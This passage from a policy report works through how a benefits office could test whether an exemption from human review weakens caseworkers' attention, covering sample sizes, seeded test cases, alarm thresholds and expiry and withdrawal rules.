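
The 0.43 measures how much the results would vary by chance. In each group, *p* is the share of errors caught, and *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of a single result:

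| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Office with the exemption | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| Comparison office | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |

Smaller falls are much harder to detect. A fall from 90% to 85% would take about 1,250 cases per group.

The formula treats every case as independent, but one careless reviewer may miss several. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of cases per reviewer and ρ is the correlation between results from the same reviewer. With 20 cases per reviewer and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, and each group needs about 660 cases, or 33 reviewers.

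That figure is conservative because lasting differences between people partly cancel out if the same people take part in both periods. The airport data also imply a correlation nearer 0.02, which would reduce the requirement to about 470. But neither figure allows for events that affect only one office, such as a new manager, so several offices on each side would give a more trustworthy answer than two large ones.

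Twenty cases are far too few to judge an individual caseworker. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Screeners needed 93 to 189 test images for a reliability of 0.7, and they recommend at least 0.8 if the result has consequences for the person tested. Their formula gives a reliability of only about 0.3 for 20 images. The benefits office should use the results to judge the exemption and leave individual scores out of caseworkers' appraisals.

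Testing on this scale would take considerable time and money. Four groups of 660 make 2,640 cases, which at 15 minutes each would take 660 hours to review while real claimants wait. If tests made up 5% of refusals, the Houston laboratory's target share, each office would need to handle about 13,200 refusals in each period. Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff. Supplies for most kinds of evidence cost little, but blood samples for the toxicology tests cost $28,901 in 2018.

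### What a small office can do

An office with six caseworkers and 2,000 refusals a year could seed about 100 cases a year. With 100 cases in each group, it could reliably detect only a fall of about 19 percentage points or more. Allowing for correlation between results from the same reviewer would raise that minimum.

The best solution is to pool results with similar offices that adopt the same exemption and use the same test cases. For airport screening, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* likewise strongly recommends combining data to get a large enough sample. The office could also drop the comparison office and test only its own caseworkers before and after the exemption starts. That would take about 200 cases in each period, but the office could no longer tell spread from a general decline.

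If neither is possible, a simple alarm can still detect a collapse in attention. The office seeds 20 cases each quarter and investigates if caseworkers miss five or more.

| True share of errors caught | Chance that the alarm goes off in a quarter |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 80% | 37% |
| 70% | 76% |
| 60% | 95% |

Even if attention never changed, the alarm would go off at least once in about 16% of years. An alarm should therefore lead to a closer look, such as a second review of 50 real refusals, before anyone withdraws the exemption.

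### Reviewers who pass the check without reviewing

Offices often try to ensure careful work by requiring a minimum reading time or a ticked box. Caseworkers can meet either requirement without thinking about the claim, much as drivers satisfied a steering sensor by nudging the wheel. Announced tests have a related weakness. *Blind testing in firearms* points out that analysts may work differently when they know they are being tested.

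Seeded cases are harder, but not impossible, to pass without reading. Caseworkers might recognise the fakes, warn one another about them, or reverse every refusal that looks doubtful. Someone who reversed all refusals would catch every seeded error, so the office should also plant correct refusals and count how often caseworkers wrongly reverse them. The airport system studied by Buser and colleagues could not measure false alarms in this way.

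A second person should also review a random sample of real refusals without seeing the first caseworker's conclusion. Together, these measures help to distinguish several problems:

| What the office sees | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Fewer seeded errors caught, only in the office with the exemption | Spread, or another change in that office |
| Fewer caught in both offices | Heavier workload, or harder test cases |
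| Seeded results steady, but second reviews find more real errors | Caseworkers recognise the tests |
| More seeded errors caught, and more correct refusals reversed | Caseworkers reverse refusals without judging them |
| Results missing for some teams or months | Monitoring has lapsed, perhaps where results are worst |

Missing results are also a problem in airports. In 2016 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recommended that the Transportation Security Administration analyse the results from airports' threat images nationally and make sure that airports submit them in full.

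### Set an expiry date and a threshold for withdrawal

The office should set both before it sees any results. An exemption without an end date tends to last, because managers soon assign the freed staff to other work. Iowa's pharmacy rules expire on 1 January 2028, and Wisconsin limited its trial to three years. US federal agencies can waive some safeguards for high-impact AI, but these waivers can be subject to annual certification and revocation, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. Agencies must also publish each waiver with a justification, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*.

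The benefits office might test for six months before the exemption starts and twelve months after, then allow three months to decide whether to renew it. Unless renewed, the exemption would expire 15 months after it starts. A much shorter trial could end before habits have formed.

If a 10-point fall is unacceptable, the threshold for withdrawing the exemption should be below 10 points. Chance pushes estimates up or down, so a 10-point threshold would catch a true fall of 10 points only about half the time. With 340 independent cases per group, a 7-point threshold would catch it 80% of the time. With that threshold, the office would withdraw the exemption by mistake in about 2% of trials if attention had not changed.

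Renewal should require more than the absence of a statistically significant fall, since a tiny study would almost never detect one. The office could require results that make a 10-point fall unlikely. If 340 cases per group show no change, the margin of error is about 6 points, which is small enough to meet that standard. With 100 cases per group, the margin is about 12 points, so the office would need to pool its data or let the exemption expire.

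Some events should suspend the exemption immediately, such as a major update to the AI system or a cluster of wrong approvals in the random sample. Wisconsin had a comparable rule for human technicians, who had to requalify if their accuracy fell below 99.8% or if they had made no final checks for six months.

Repeated short extensions without new data are a sign that the expiry date no longer limits the exemption, so someone whose budget doesn't benefit from the exemption should decide whether to extend it. The office needs to keep enough trained caseworkers to review all renewals again, or it will be unable to withdraw the exemption in practice. After a withdrawal, seeding should continue for several months to check for carryover.
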